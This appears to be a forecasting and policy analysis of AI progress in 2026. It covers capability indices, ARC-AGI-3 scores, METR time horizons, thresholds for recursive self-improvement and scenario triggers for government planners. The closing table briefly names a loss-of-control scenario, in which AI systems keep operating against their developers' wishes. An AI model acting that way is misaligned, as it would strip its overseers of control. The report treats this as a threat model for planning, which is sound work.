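The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many tests into one number. The best score rose from 150 in August 2025, for OpenAI's GPT-5, to 167 in September 2026, for GPT-6 Astra, or about 16 points a year. Epoch's two estimates of the trend since 2024, 14 and 15 points a year, would have put the best score at 165 or 166. Astra was therefore less than two months ahead of the trend, far short of the ten years of extra progress that AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity.

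Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that capabilities grew about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. By this measure, progress sped up once, in 2024, and has continued at roughly the new rate since.

ARC-AGI-3 looks completely different. It tests whether AI can work out unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, published these best scores during 2026:

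| Date | Model | Score | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | 1 to 199 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | 1 to 2.3 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 1.7 to 1 |

Over the same six months, the Epoch index would have risen by seven or eight points at its usual rate.

Part of the contrast comes from the scale. A percentage can't go below 0 or above 100, so steady improvement looks flat at first, then steep, then flat again. The last column removes much of this effect. The odds doubled about every three weeks, both between March and July and between July and September. Three points are too few to establish a trend, but they fit very fast, smooth improvement at least as well as a jump. Sarma and colleagues describe a similar finding from 2023, in which new abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly looked gradual once researchers replaced all-or-nothing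 scoring with a finer measure.

The Epoch index also combines many tests. If twenty tests each went from nearly impossible to nearly solved within six months, but at different times, the combined score could still rise steadily. Designers of a new test choose problems that current AI can't do, so the first scores are low by design. ARC-AGI-3 also had no earlier trend to compare its later scores with.

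The software around the model also affects the score. The 62.7 per cent comes from ARC Prize's standard setup, which is the same for all models. On the same day, the same Astra model scored 99.9 per cent in a setup with memory-management features that OpenAI had designed.

The index is the better guide to overall progress, but a planner shouldn't rely on it alone, because one combined number might barely move even if AI suddenly became able to break into power stations.

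### How fast progress is

METR's time horizons give the clearest numbers for speed, although the doubling time depends on the period and the success rate. The first three rows come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) and use a 50 per cent success rate. The last row comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) and uses 80 per cent.

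| Period or source | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | About 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| UK AI Security Institute | 4.2 months | 7 times |

A correction in March lowered METR's recent values by up to 20 per cent, or about a month of progress at the fastest of these rates.

A hyperbola would produce doubling times that keep getting shorter. But a single change of pace around 2024 would also make the average doubling time since 2024 shorter than the average since 2019, and that explanation fits the Epoch index better. More measurements would normally settle the matter, but METR's current tasks cannot reliably measure longer horizons, just as the difference between the two curves starts to matter. In May, METR put Mythos Preview's 50 per cent horizon at "at least" 16 hours and warned that values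 above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

All of these rates describe the approach to a takeoff, so none of them gives its length. The AI Futures Project changed its model in August to include the time needed to train a new system before software improvements take effect, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead, one of its forecasters, also rules out takeoffs shorter than six months in a quarter of his simulations, to allow for bottlenecks the model might miss. He thinks takeoffs of more than five years are quite unlikely, because AI would help design and make hardware. These are modelling choices, so they are much weaker evidence than the measurements.

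Takeoff has not started by Christiano's test, which uses world output. Sarma and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that AI's effects on productivity were not yet visible in aggregate statistics.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The figure is self-reported and based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Anthropic has reported no sustained doubling of the pace of progress.

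The two statements are compatible. Suppose a research project consists of steps that have to happen in order, and AI does 26 per cent of the work instantly while people do the rest as before. The project then takes 74 per cent as long, so research goes about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace this way, AI would have to do half the work instantly. A finding that the pace has not doubled is also consistent with a large speed-up, such as 1.8 times the old pace.

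How much AI helps the remaining human researchers is even less certain. The AI Futures Project cites an April 2026 survey of Anthropic staff, who estimated that AI sped up their coding fourfold on average. A METR study found speed-ups of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought these were too low because people who found AI useful were less likely to take part. People can also badly misjudge how much AI helps them. In an earlier METR experiment described by Sarma and colleagues, experienced programmers were 19 per cent slower with AI but believed they had been 20 per cent faster.

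The difference matters because the AI Futures Project uses coding speed-up to forecast the Automated Coder. In its simplest model, the speed-up is u, and u − 1 doubles at a fixed interval. Kokotajlo's estimates are a speed-up of 2 now, a doubling every five months, and a speed-up of 20 when the Automated Coder arrives. So u − 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Changing only the present speed-up gives very different dates:

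| Speed-up in August 2026 | Months to reach 20 times | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times (Anthropic staff) | 13 | September 2027 |
| 2 times (Kokotajlo) | 21 | May 2028 |
| 1.2 times (METR, high) | 33 | May 2029 |
| 1.04 times (METR, low) | 44 | April 2030 |

The doubling time is also unreliable because it draws on Anthropic's surveys. The reported figure rose from 1.25 to 4 times in seven months, but the first is a median among 30 heavy users and the second is an average from a later survey, so they are not directly comparable.

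Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the feedback loop is strong enough to sustain itself. By *self-sustaining acceleration* they mean that AI progress would speed up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. In their main calculation, this requires the product of three quantities to exceed 1:

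return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI capability > 1

The first factor is how much algorithms improve when research effort grows by 1 per cent, allowing for ideas getting harder or easier to find. The other two are how much more effective research becomes as AI improves, and how much AI improves as algorithms do. Because the three are multiplied together, a low value for any of them lowers the product.

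From existing data, they calculate that each extra point on the Epoch index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. They roughly estimate that each point has actually raised it by 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, and that this gain is rising. If the index rises 15 points a year, a gain of 9 per cent per point would make research 3.6 times as productive after a year, but the 15 per cent threshold requires it to be about eight times as productive. The 9 per cent figure relies on reported speed-ups among engineers, which are themselves uncertain.

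A loop below the threshold can still amplify progress a great deal. Nine is 60 per cent of 15, so in a simplified version each round of progress produces another round 60 per cent as large. The rounds add up to 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5 times the original push. At 90 per cent of the threshold they would add up to ten times the push, and at 100 per cent the sum would have no limit. Outside growth in computing power would make progress faster still. Progress just below the threshold could therefore look much like progress just above it for quite a while.

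Cunningham and colleagues also explain how a loop could pass the threshold and then stall, which they call a growth spurt. If AI can improve only one of two necessary steps in training, the other step soon limits progress, as building did in the earlier example of designing houses. AI could also become very good at improving algorithms, where it is easy to check whether a change worked, without improving much at the broader tasks the economy needs. On the axes, that would be an intelligence explosion with little change in the outside world.

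### Turning forecasts into triggers

Sarma and colleagues, in their review for RAND, advise planners to treat forecasts as "scenario-structuring tools" instead of planning for a single date. Defence planners do the same when they prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of the review, and the human reviewers found invented references and overconfident claims in the drafts. The advice is fairly conventional and easy to judge on its merits, but the review also assesses evidence about the companies whose models helped to write it.

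It recommends deciding in advance which observations should make planners revise their assumptions, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would undermine plans that assume a long wait. If METR's horizon doubles every four months from 16 hours in March 2026, it will reach 80 hours, or two working weeks, around the end of the year, though METR couldn't reliably confirm this with its current tasks. Anthropic's 26 per cent is about halfway to the 50 per cent mark for AI research, but work that Claude "leads" under supervision may not count as automated.

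Sarma and colleagues also warn against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional examinations and saturated difficult tests without dramatic policy change, partly because people dispute what each result means. So a trigger should start a review, with possible responses prepared in advance. The reviews would have to be frequent, because test results can date quickly. The RAND text describes the best models as well below expert level on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By September, Epoch had declared FrontierMath's hardest tier saturated after Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

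Different policies need different triggers. The review would base security measures on what AI can demonstrably do, even before its release, and help for workers on observed effects such as job losses. The government would still have to prepare that help in advance, since new unemployment programmes take years to set up.

Forecasters can help choose triggers by saying beforehand what would change their minds. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot in which eight experts and ten successful forecasters estimated the chance of rapid acceleration under several hypothetical test results. A result that would hardly change anyone's estimate makes a poor trigger. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute similarly asked its panel about catastrophes under specific scenarios of AI progress. The answers could show the ministry which scenarios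 matter most.

The ministry could use observations like these to decide when the world has moved from one type of scenario to another. The cutoffs for the Epoch index are only suggestions.

| Observation | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| The Epoch index stays flat for a year while spending on computing power keeps growing | Fast, smooth progress | Plateau |
| The index rises 30 points, or two years' progress, within three months | Fast, smooth progress | Abrupt takeoff |
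| Each index point raises research productivity by more than 15 per cent, and outsiders confirm it | Feedback that fades | Self-sustaining acceleration |
| One developer gets a year ahead of all others | Several comparable developers | One clear leader |
| National productivity growth rises sharply and stays high | Change mostly inside AI companies | Change throughout the economy |
| AI systems keep operating against their developer's wishes, with no clear way to stop them | Human control | Loss of control |

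The July attack on Hugging Face is relevant to the last row but did not meet its condition. Outsiders can already check the first two rows, but the third is much harder to check because most of the evidence is inside the companies. Cunningham and colleagues ask the companies to publish how quickly their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people and computing power, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI.
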